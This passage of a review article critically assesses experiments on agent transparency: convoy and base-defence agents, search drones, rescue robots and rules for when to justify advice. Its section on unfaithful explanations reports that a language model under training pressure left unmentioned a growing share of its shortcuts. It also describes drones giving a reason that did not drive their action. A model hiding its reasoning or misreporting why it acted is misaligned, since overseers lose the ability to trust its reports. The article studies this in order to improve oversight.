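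In the first experiment, people who saw the longest message, which gave the age of the information as well as the reason, accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw the reason alone (*p* = 0.016). They accepted nearly as many as people who saw no reason at all. Wright and colleagues think that the extra item was ambiguous and encouraged people to defer to the agent. People cannot tell from a report's age whether the danger is still there. For example, an hour-old warning may seem recent even if the commander cleared the road ten minutes ago.

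People with the longest message also scored better on questions about what was around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants gave more attention to their surroundings and less to the route decision, which would fit their lower ratings of time pressure. A designer who measured only awareness of the surroundings would have chosen the message that led to more bad decisions.

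In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, everyone's map now showed possible dangers on the alternative route as well as the planned one. RoboLeader's reasons were also much longer, listing the events on both routes and the weight given to each. People accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions with the recommendation alone, 0.90 with reasons, and 1.50 with reasons and the age of the information. None of these differences was significant, but as in the first experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions with reasons and the age of the information than with reasons alone. Of the four people who accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, most had the longest message.

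A better map therefore seems to protect people from bad suggestions about as well as a reason does. But total scores were about 13.3 out of 18 in all three groups, lower than in the first experiment, even though people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. These scores imply that people rejected three or four of the 12 good suggestions, compared with about one before. Seeing the dangers on the other road probably made people reluctant to take it, and RoboLeader's account of how it had weighed the dangers did not overcome that reluctance. Counting only wrong acceptances would make it look as if the richer display had improved decisions.

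Decisions also took longer in the second experiment with either kind of reason (12.5 seconds) than with the recommendation alone (10.9 seconds). Participants were not penalized for the extra time, because they had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion and the simulation then paused until they decided.

### Plans for defending a base

Two experiments on base defence tested something closer to the full SAT model. The earlier, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), had each participant complete eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong given outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

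Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response times did not. The highest level did not have the harmful effect of RoboLeader's longest message, possibly because a forecast gives the operator something to compare with the mission's needs. If the commander wants speed above all, for example, an arrival time shows whether the plan is fast enough, whereas the age of a report is harder to use in a decision.

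The second experiment comes from IMPACT, a US military project on controlling many vehicles from one station. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again had an agent help people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. A systematic review, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reports that greater transparency led to more correct decisions in both base-defence experiments, but slower responses to the agent's plans only in the IMPACT experiment. Fuller displays may therefore slow people down in some cases.

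### Whether the results carry over to other tasks

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, found 17 that met their criteria, and grouped them by what the operator had to do.

In six experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals, as in the base-defence missions. More transparency generally helped them accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and none of the experiments found a change in workload. Responses were slower with more transparency in one experiment, faster in two and no different in another. Only one experiment measured situation awareness. Its participants did better on SAGAT, which tests what people know, but their self-ratings on SART did not change.

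The review mentions no study in which transparency reduced decision accuracy. But its criteria excluded technical reports, and the six proposal experiments it describes don't include the RoboLeader convoy task, in which a longer explanation led to worse decisions than a shorter one. The evidence on transparency is probably somewhat less favourable than the review suggests.

Five experiments had people supervise automation and step in when necessary. Most found better performance, often with lower workload. The three most informative, by Skraaning and Jamieson, tested licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the display showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and operators detected more faults and responded to them faster. In the second, the system also announced which equipment had failed and why, and operators rated their situation awareness higher.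 Messages without the reason brought no such improvement. This is one of the few comparisons in this research between something like a status report and an explanation, though it relies on self-ratings.

The third nuclear experiment had the opposite result. An agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens displayed its past and present activities. Operators with these screens noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the agent and the plant was too much, and that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. If so, showing the same information in a different place might have helped.

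In the remaining six experiments, people only monitored the automation, and the results showed no clear pattern. Almost none measured performance, since participants had little to do and therefore few decisions that an explanation could improve.

Twelve of the review's 17 experiments used people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Many papers reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect, so the review describes the direction of results more reliably than their size. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi averaged the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance in general. This does not show that transparency is useless, because an average over ten studies will be uncertain if some displays help a lot and others distract.

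### Which details to show

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have avoided some of this variation by using nearly the same task in a series of experiments. Participants choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Conditions along the way, such as rain or traffic, change these figures. An automated aid recommends one vehicle but occasionally leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

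The fuller displays include a graph of how the aid calculated each figure. If the aid has not accounted for rain that will slow the first vehicle, a rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph. The operator can find the error by comparing the two, without redoing the whole calculation.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, reduced workload and increased trust. Telling people how confident the aid was did not improve accuracy. A label such as "highly confident" gives an operator no reasoning to check, unlike the justifications in the Texas A&M uncertainty experiment.

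Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied the aid's reasoning and its recommendation separately. They gave 142 students no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. The medium display showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The high display also showed which conditions had gone into each score.

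Among people who received a recommendation, those who also had either kind of additional information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. This was better than the aid's own accuracy (82.5%) and the students' unaided accuracy in training (86%), although practice may have contributed. Without a recommendation, the additional information made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the additional information helped only when a recommendation accompanied it. The evidence for "only" is weak, because a direct test of whether the benefit differed with and without a recommendation was not significant (*p* = 0.28).

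More surprisingly, correct decisions took longer with the medium amount of additional information (19.9 seconds on average) than with the large amount (15.7) or none (14.2). People given the large amount also reported lower workload and more trust than those given the medium amount. An operator who sees only a final score has to reconstruct the calculation, but a graph of the score's components lets them check it at a glance. Showing more reasoning can therefore save time if it replaces work the operator would otherwise do.

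This helps explain the RoboLeader results. The amount of text seems to matter less than whether operators can compare each addition with what they already know. They could do this with the name of a danger, by looking for a message from the commander about it, but apparently not with the age of the report. These findings come from different tasks and displays, however, and no experiment here has tested the two kinds of addition side by side.

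### Less favourable results from 2025

Later that year, the same research group failed to replicate its finding on accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Students had at most 24 seconds per decision in the first experiment and 30 in the second.

In the first, people accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one, but they were no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The fuller display only made them more inclined to agree, much like the persuasive explanation in the worked example. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) had already noted a study in which this tendency made decisions less accurate.

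Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the first experiment's design explained its result. Participants could study each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and missions with simple and full displays came in mixed order, which may have kept them from settling on a way to use the graphs. The second experiment removed both features, yet the fuller display still did not make decisions more accurate overall. But when the researchers pooled all their work with this task, they found that greater transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The pooled result deserves more weight than one pair of experiments, although it comes from one research group using one task with mostly student participants.

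The two experiments mainly tested the effect of letting operators choose, in some missions, whether to see the full display. Tatasciore and colleagues expected operators to study the reasoning more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants asked for it in 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when they stood to lose more money by being wrong. In the second experiment, almost a quarter of participants never asked. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, and in the first experiment participants rated their workload higher when they could choose.

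Designs that provide explanations only on demand risk having them go unused. Participants could request the full display without waiting or cluttering the screen, but more often than not they didn't.

### What a real deadline changes

Participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues had 60 seconds but typically needed fewer than 20, so they were under little time pressure. In an earlier experiment from the same university, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either a comfortable 25 seconds or a tight 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's advice (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*).

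With only 12 seconds to decide, people used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but did not offset the effects of the shorter deadline. Seeing the reasoning can therefore help an operator in a hurry, but that operator should not be expected to decide as well as one with time to study it.

An operator cannot read the full text of the invented Drone 2 plan in twelve seconds, let alone check it. The Level 2 reason could instead appear on the map as a camera symbol beside the drone, with a cross through it to show at a glance that the camera had failed. The cross works only if the system knows about the fault. If only the operator knows, the symbol has to be noticeable enough to remind them that the plan depends on the camera.

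## Drone swarms: wrong explanations and overloaded operators

In the convoy and base-defence missions, a stated reason could show the operator what the agent had overlooked. But a reason can also come from the same mistake as the decision. If a search drone's software mistakes a rock for a person, the drone will circle the rock and give "person detected" as its reason. That explanation fits the drone's movements, so it may make the mistake more convincing than no explanation would. The operator could check the camera picture, but other drones may be sending messages at the same time.

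### An interface for four search drones

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied this problem with DroneResponse, a platform for emergency searches. Its screen shows a map with four colour-coded drones and a panel with each drone's status and camera picture. The drones automatically slow down in bad weather, follow people they detect and fly home when the battery is low, but the operator supervises and can override them. DroneResponse gives explanations without being asked because the researchers thought these missions were too urgent for operators to have to request them.

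In the first version, a box showed the drone's action, the reason for it, and the changes in speed and altitude. When 26 students on a drone software course watched recordings of it, 83% could not follow or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then moved the essentials to a short label beside the drone on the map, which paired an event with an action, such as mist with flying lower and slower. The larger box, now with camera frames, appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. A blinking icon showed that a drone needed a human to take over.

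Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested the new version with five videos of recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long. On Mechanical Turk, 109 people without drone experience each answered questions about one video, and the researchers analysed 78 of these responses. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. Participants imagined they were emergency responders monitoring a search. The researchers froze the video after a drone had explained itself, then asked participants what was going on. The table gives the novices' results.

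| Video | What the drones reported | Was it true? | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No | 23% | 66.0 |
| 2 | Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | Mist and a person, in short messages | Only the person | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| 4 | Mist and a person, in detailed messages | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A new route and a failed return command | Yes | 49% | 74.0 |

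"Mission status" is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the conditions around the drone, its changes in speed and altitude, and whether its action was justified. The score fell from 62.5% when a single drone had made the right decision to 23% when it had made the wrong one. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted that there was a person in the first video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

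### Whether the explanations caused the mistakes

The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because everyone saw explanations. It filled only half of the design that the claim needs.

| | Drone right | Drone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 62.5% | 23% |
| Without explanation | Not measured | Not measured |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people without explanations would have scored 60% when the drone was right and 45% when it was wrong. The explanation would then have lowered their score by 22 points when the drone was wrong and barely raised it when the drone was right. If they would instead have scored 40% and 15%, the explanation would have helped in both cases. The published results fit either possibility. Even without an explanation, a drone that breaks off its search to circle one spot suggests that it has found somebody.

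The first video may also have been harder. It showed an object on the ground that the software had mistaken for a person, while the second showed mist, which affects the whole picture. Ten of the novices' 15 complaints about objects being hard to recognise in the camera picture concerned the first video, and one concerned the second. About 81% of those who watched the first video said they had checked the camera picture or wanted to. If people checked the picture and still couldn't tell a person from an object, their mistake was not automation bias in the usual sense.

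The false mist in the third video is better evidence of people accepting a report unchecked, because anyone who looked should have seen easily that the air was clear. All seven experienced participants confirmed the real person in that video, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong about the mist. Most novices who watched the third or fourth video looked at the camera picture from at least one of the reporting drones, but only about 20% looked at both. Checking only one could be sensible, since a possible victim matters more than the weather, and one experienced participant said that weather alerts hardly seemed important. It is still a failure to check, but a lack of time could cause it whether or not the drones explained themselves.

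The researchers could easily have run a fair test by showing the same flight with and without mist, and each version with and without the message, because they had added weather effects to some of their clips with editing software. Any difference between the two versions would then come from the drone being right or wrong rather than from a different scene.

The study's sample is a smaller weakness. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang discarded 31 answers as vague or irrelevant, and some of those may have come from people who did not understand the mission. The exclusions they list would also leave 75 novices, not 78.

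### Short and detailed messages

The third and fourth videos both contained a real person and false mist, so their results can be compared by message length. With short messages, 64% of novices understood both events and the drones' responses to them, compared with 48% with detailed messages. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend leaving out operational details when several drones act at once.

The recommendation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports no significance test. If the 78 novices were spread evenly, about 16 people saw each video, and a 16-point gap between two groups of that size would arise by chance at least one time in three. The fifth video apparently kept the detailed messages, yet 70% of its viewers followed both events. Two results also contradict each other, because only 25% of the fourth video's viewers reportedly recognised that a drone had switched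 from searching to tracking, while 48% reportedly understood both that response and another.

Shorter messages did not lower workload (86.0 with short messages, 84.5 with detailed ones). Workload was clearly lower in the fifth video, where two events also happened at once but people did not have to compare the map with the camera pictures. Switching between the map and the pictures may have been more tiring than reading. The most common complaint overall was that things happened too fast, and it came mostly from people who had seen two events at once.

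### When alerts take over the operator's attention

In an Aalborg University experiment, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (*Show Me What's Wrong*, 2024) varied the operator's load by having novices, mostly students, supervise either three or six simulated robots. The robots moved back and forth across a map, much as mapping drones do. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray from its path. After six seconds off the path, it either returned by itself or stopped. In half of the sessions, a warning icon appeared beside the robot's name in a list at the side of the screen, while in the other half participants had to notice the deviation on the map. The researchers analysed results from 21 people, each of whom completed all four combinations of robot number and warning condition.

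Warnings helped people redirect a straying robot about two seconds sooner with six robots and about one second sooner with three. With six robots, warnings also reduced the median number of complete stops per session from two to zero. These are considerable benefits for an icon that gave no reason. However, every warning was correct, so the experiment could not show how people would respond to a false one.

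In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. One said that after dealing with a warning, they returned to the list and found that another robot had already strayed. Bahodi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of overview, although they did not test situation awareness directly. In the nuclear experiment, extra screens about the automation may also have drawn operators' attention away from the plant. A paragraph of reasons in the same list would probably hold attention longer than a bare icon. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map instead.

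People also rated the robots as more capable when there were six of them. This was partly because the total number of deviations stayed the same, so each robot strayed half as often. But people with six robots and no warnings were also too slow to correct every deviation, so they saw more robots recover unaided. One participant said this had increased their trust. Operators can therefore come to trust robots more because they are falling behind, even though the robots are no better at recovering.

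### Trust from a good record and trust from visible reasoning

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, had 32 people work with a swarm under different levels of reliability and transparency. People who trusted the swarm relied on it heavily and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections of the swarm's bad advice, and trust based on transparency with more. In the earlier formula, *b*, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, is therefore higher with the first kind of trust and lower with the second.

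This makes sense if a good record leads people to think checking is a waste of time, while visible reasoning gives them something to check. Banerjee and colleagues suspected a similar lapse when success in their robot experiment dipped at 90% accuracy, though their evidence for it was weak. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency matters most when the swarm is highly reliable, but that is also when its benefit is hardest to measure. In 40 recommendations from a swarm that is right 95% of the time, a participant meets two errors, so their rate of correct rejection can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The findings are also correlations, so people who like to check may have drawn more trust from transparency in the first place.

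Trust followed a different pattern in another task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted a more reliable aid more (3.14 compared with 2.30), but greater transparency had no effect on trust. It did make correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds compared with 18.0) and lower workload.

Hussein and colleagues found that transparency was associated with catching errors, whereas Agrawal and Cleland-Huang think that explanations hid them. The difference may depend on whether the explanation contains independent evidence. Suppose that half of a drone's reports of people are correct. If the drone adds "following because a person was detected" to every report, true or false, the explanation adds no information, and the probability of a real person is still 50%. An operator who treats it as independent evidence, and assumes it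 is three times as likely to accompany a true report as a false one, will put the probability at 75%.

A camera picture is different because it can disagree with the drone. Suppose that a real person looks like one in 90% of pictures and a rock does in 20%. If the operator looks and sees a person, the probability rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the operator sees no person, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reason that only restates the drone's conclusion can raise confidence without providing new information.

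### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

In the first video, the drone followed an object because its software had classified the object as a person. The drone's explanation correctly reported this reason, but the classification was wrong, and a sharp enough camera picture would have revealed the error.

An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason did not drive the decision. For example, a drone might descend because its altitude sensor is failing but report mist as the reason. If there really is mist, the operator sees it in the camera picture, approves the descent and never learns about the sensor. Checking the explanation has then made things worse, because the mist is real but had nothing to do with the descent.

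How likely this is depends on how the system produces its messages. DroneResponse drones follow fixed rules for moving between states such as searching and tracking, so a message tied to a rule should name the condition that triggered it. A language model that writes its reasons as free text is not tied to a rule in this way. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. During that run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

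Operators can't detect an unfaithful explanation during a search, but engineers can look for one beforehand. For example, they could replay the imagined flight in a simulator without the mist. If the drone still descends, the mist was not the reason. The swarm experiments described here did not include unfaithful explanations, so they did not measure how often operators would believe them.

People can misunderstand even a true and faithful message. "Person, 97%" might mean that the software is 97% sure the shape is a human. A hurried rescuer could take it to mean a 97% chance that the drone has found the missing hiker, when the picture shows a jogger.

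### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to keep messages short while the operator is busy, though as shown above, the swarm evidence for it is weak. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) adds some indirect evidence. In the study, 19 pairs of students worked with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent's explanations affected trust but not mental demand, which suggests that simple explanations need not overload people. However, the task did not involve an emergency. Eloy and colleagues also found that when the agent communicated less, the two students trusted each other less and the team was less cohesive, so cutting messages can also harm teamwork.

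Shorter explanations are not always faster to use, as the experiments on choosing between two vehicles showed. But the extra detail in those experiments saved people a calculation, and knowing a drone's exact change in altitude probably does not.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also tested ways of drawing attention to the right drone. When the blinking icon appeared in the fifth video, six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would take control. The researchers did not compare the icon with a plain message, and they tested the labels, coloured borders and camera frames only in combination, so it is unclear which of these features helped. The camera frames in the explanation box usefully put evidence next to the claim, but some people looked at them instead of the live picture. That would be a problem if the drone selected the one frame in which a rock looked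 most like a person.

More seriously, their rule of giving details only when the drone's confidence is low hides the evidence when the drone is wrong with high confidence, and those are the errors operators most need help to catch. In the third video, the drone was highly confident about mist that did not exist, so the interface left out the detailed explanation. The rule does save reading time when high confidence is justified. A safer version would always show a small camera picture beside the label and use confidence only to decide how much text to add.

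Providing detail on request would avoid that problem if people asked at the right moments. But participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' study mostly did not ask, and a swarm operator has less time to ask than they did. Operators may also not ask when the short message is wrong but sounds plausible.

### Remedies that remain proposals

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that when a drone acts despite low confidence, the message should prompt the operator to inspect the camera image and confirm or reject the decision. They expect this to work better than showing a confidence score but acknowledge that it would increase the operator's load. They also suggest ranking explanations by how uncertain the drone is and how much harm a mistake would do.

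Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report of mist is 10% likely to be wrong and would waste one minute of searching, while a report of a person is 20% likely to be wrong and would pull a drone away for five minutes. Leaving the mist report unchecked loses 0.1 minutes on average and leaving the person report unchecked loses one minute, so the operator should check the person report first. But this ranking depends on the drone's estimate of its uncertainty, so it would have placed the false mist, which the drone reported with high confidence, near the bottom.

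Eloy and colleagues, like the National Academies, also suggest saving complex explanations for a review after the action. A review could show an operator that the drones often confuse rocks with people, which would help on the next search but come too late for the current one.

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose that the system adjust its explanations to the operator's state without being asked. Software would estimate workload, stress, emotion and trust from sensor recordings of brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. An overloaded operator would get a short summary, and a stressed one would get a calming explanation early on. The framework is conceptual, so it offers no evidence that the estimates would be accurate or that operators would decide better.

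Some of its rules also have the wrong goal. To restore trust when the AI performs badly, the framework recommends explanations that correct, offer a fallback or reassure. But an operator who has just seen two drones chase rocks should trust the third report less. A correction or a fallback could help, but reassurance would lead the operator to trust the system more than its reliability warrants.

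The University of Southampton describes a planned project that would apply a similar idea to drone swarms. Operators would identify casualties in a disaster scenario while researchers recorded error-related potentials, which are brain signals that occur when a person perceives something going wrong. The swarm would change its explanations in response and act more independently when the operator's trust was high. But an operator who accepted a convincing explanation for a wrong decision would not notice the error and so would produce no signal. The swarm could then gain independence when it most needed supervision.

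## Search and rescue: how often a robot should explain itself

Software that adapts its explanations to an operator's brain signals is still a proposal, but designers can already choose whether a robot explains every unexpected action, explains only when asked, or never explains. Search and rescue is a good setting for comparing these policies because a damaged building rarely matches the team's original plan, and each message takes attention away from the search.

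### A rescue mission in Minecraft

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, had 60 people, mostly young adults, work with a robot that searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Participants watched the robot's camera feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map that showed the building before the collapse. The researchers told them that the robot was autonomous, but a trained member of the research team steered it and answered their chat messages with scripted phrases.

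In each of two 20-minute missions, four blockages and four unexpected openings made the robot leave its planned route. The second mission added a collapsing wall and critically injured victims whom the team had to reach within ten minutes. In all four conditions, the robot sent status updates, such as which room it would search next. The conditions differed in how it handled explanations, and 15 people took part in each.

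| Condition | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Always explain | Explained departures from the plan without being asked, and also answered questions |
| Explain if asked | Gave an explanation only when the participant asked for one |
| Pull prime | Did the same as "explain if asked", but participants had practised starting the conversation during training |
| Never explain | Answered requests for an explanation with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that" |

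The pull-prime condition was added after a pilot in which most people never asked the robot anything. The training made people ask more questions, mostly about where the robot was and what it had found, but they did not ask "why" more often than people in the "explain if asked" condition.

The never-explain robot sent only status reports, so the experiment tested whether adding explanations to them helped, and found no clear benefit. The four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they recorded correctly (*p* = 0.73), in workload (*p* = 0.42) or in trust. Workload was high in all four groups, averaging 24.5 out of 30.

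The only sign of a difference was in how accurately people marked blockages and openings, which Chiou and colleagues used to measure shared situation awareness. People in the always-explain group did better than those in the pull-prime group (*p* = 0.020), but not measurably better than those who got no explanations. The first result is weak because the overall test across the four groups was not significant (*p* = 0.14), and with six possible pairs of groups, at least one pair would differ this much by chance in roughly one experiment in eleven.

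Explanations may still have helped somewhat. With 15 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was about one standard deviation or more. The always-explain group also had the least Minecraft experience, rating it 3.27 out of 7 compared with 5.73 in the "explain if asked" group, which could have hidden a benefit. And participants could often see on camera why the robot had turned around, so being told that debris was blocking the door added little if they were already looking at it.

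### What a "moderate" number of explanations means

Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of explanation works best, but their data do not show that a robot should explain about half of its unexpected actions. They counted a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question. When the always-explain robot volunteered a reason, they counted it as pushed information, along with status updates. By this count, the always-explain robot gave fewer explanations than the robots that waited for questions.

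The conclusion comes from a regression across the 120 missions, which estimated how map accuracy varied with the number of explanations, *x*. Explanations contributed 8.65*x* − 3.80*x*² to the predicted accuracy. If *x* is the plain count per mission, this is highest at

*x* = 8.65 / (2 × 3.80) ≈ 1.1

The corresponding curve for victims peaks at 1.0. "Moderate" therefore means about one answered "why" question in 20 minutes, and the predicted benefit disappears at a little over two. This is a correlation, so it may only show that people who have lost track of the robot ask more questions. It also doesn't show how many explanations the robot should volunteer.

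The results for pushed information do not settle that either. A moderate amount was best for map accuracy. The published coefficients for victims have the opposite signs, so a moderate amount was worst, although the article describes it as beneficial. The amount of pushed information also varied between conditions, which the researchers had not planned, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the explanations.

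### The cost of asking

The best argument for volunteering explanations is that asking for them takes work. Chiou and colleagues list five steps: working out what one needs to know, wording the question, sending it, watching for the answer and taking it in. A volunteered explanation requires only the last two. But people must read it even if they weren't puzzled, and a steady stream of messages could overload them or make them passive.

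As an invented example, suppose a person needs three seconds to read a volunteered explanation, but 12 seconds to ask for one and read it. With eight departures from the plan, as in each Minecraft mission, always explaining takes 24 seconds. Explaining on request takes 12 seconds for each departure that puzzles the person, so volunteering saves time if more than two of the eight are puzzling. Fewer may be puzzling when the camera picture is clear, and many more when smoke is in front of the lens. The calculation also assumes that puzzled people ask. If they guess instead, as many apparently did in the pilot, the harm is a wrong mark on the map rather than a few lost seconds.

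*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022) compared status reports with reasons more directly. In this online experiment from Delft University of Technology, 72 people rescued victims with a simulated robot. The robot either stayed silent, said what it was doing, said what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Communication in general raised trust in the robot, with no evidence of higher workload. Adding reasons increased reliance on it.

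Each person completed one mission in which they and the robot divided the work and one in which they depended heavily on each other, for example because the robot could not carry critically injured adults. When they depended on each other, only the robot that always gave reasons produced better situation awareness than the silent one. This makes sense, since someone who has to help lift a victim needs to know why the robot is heading elsewhere. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, likewise concludes that the effects of explanations depend on how much the person and the agent need each other. In Minecraft, participants mostly recorded what the robot found and had little reason to change their plans when it changed its route.

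### A rule for when to justify a recommendation

A robot could avoid both extremes by explaining itself only when it has probably surprised someone. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) studied a household robot and found that the more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues had already turned this idea into a rule in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023). They use "justification" for an explanation that the robot gives when expectations don't match, in order to convince the person.

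Their test case is a game in which a player digs for treasure in a maze while drones fly ahead with imperfect sensors. The drones maintain a map of how likely each square is to hold treasure and recommend a path to the player. After each new set of readings, the software takes these steps:

1. It updates the map and calculates the best path for the player.
2. It estimates which path the player expects. It cannot observe this, so it assumes that the player still believes what the drones last communicated.
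3. It calculates *D*, the difference between the reward it expects from its own plan and the reward the player expects from theirs.
4. It calculates *T*, a measure of how much the two paths differ. Each square that lies on only one of the paths adds *g* to the power *d*, where *d* is its distance from the player and *g* is a number below one. Differences close to the player therefore count for more.
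5. It takes the value of a justification, *V*, to be the largest of *αD*, *βT* and *γD* + *κT*, where the Greek letters are weights that the designers choose.
6. It justifies the recommendation if *V* is greater than *C*, the cost of interrupting the player.

Suppose the new path promises 0.4 more treasures than the old one. Let *g* = 0.8, *α* = 5, *β* = 1, *γ* = 2.5, *κ* = 0.5 and *C* = 3, all invented. If the paths separate immediately and differ in two squares at each of the distances 1, 2 and 3, then

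*T* = 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) ≈ 3.9

The three candidates for *V* are 2.0, 3.9 and about 3.0. The largest, 3.9, exceeds the cost, so the drones justify the change. If the same differences lie 8, 9 and 10 squares away, *T* is only about 0.8 and *V* is 2.0, so the drones change the path without comment. The player has time to get used to a change that far ahead, and the path may change again before they reach it.

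The rule depends on the assumption in step 2. A player with outside knowledge, like the commander's messages in the RoboLeader experiments, may be surprised when the software predicts no surprise. The rule also prompts explanations only when the advice changes, so it can miss a consistent error. If a faulty sensor keeps sending the player to the same empty square, the path never changes and the drones never explain it.

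### Evidence for the timing

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed recordings of three 21-turn games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The recordings paused whenever a justification was possible, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful one would be.

| Timing | Justifications per game | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
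| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the rule called for one | 5 | 4.16 |

The rule and the fixed interval produced the same number of justifications, so the rule's advantage came from better timing rather than fewer justifications. Part of that advantage follows from the design of the justifications, which compare the new path with the old one and so contain little when the path has barely changed. If five of the 21 moments in the every-turn game were as useful as those the rule selected, the other 16 averaged only about 1.8 for usefulness.

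The students were watching someone else's game, so their ratings do not show whether the rule leads to better decisions than constant explanation. The larger experiment that followed did not test this either, because it used the rule for everyone who received justifications.

There is little other evidence on frequency. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 12 people followed a robot guide dog that described its movements in messages of about eight words. Ten of them were sighted and wore eye masks. Participants generally rated messages every three seconds higher than messages every two seconds. But the more frequent messages also drew on more camera images, so frequency was not the only difference.

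### Justifications that improved play but not trust

In the larger experiment, 91 online players each had two rounds of 60 turns to find up to 25 treasures. Some saw policy-based justifications, which compared the expected results of the two paths, for example by giving the average number of treasures each would yield. Others saw environment-based justifications, which showed how the probability of finding treasure had changed at the old and new destinations or across the whole map. A control group saw the recommended path without justification.

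| Measure | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players with policy-based justifications found significantly more treasure than either other group. They also moved faster than players with no justification (*p* = 0.047), despite having more to read, perhaps because the comparison meant they had less to work out themselves. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

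Yet players trusted the drones significantly less with policy-based justifications than with environment-based ones (*p* = 0.019), though neither group's trust differed significantly from the control group's. A designer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the probability maps and lost about 1.5 treasures per player.

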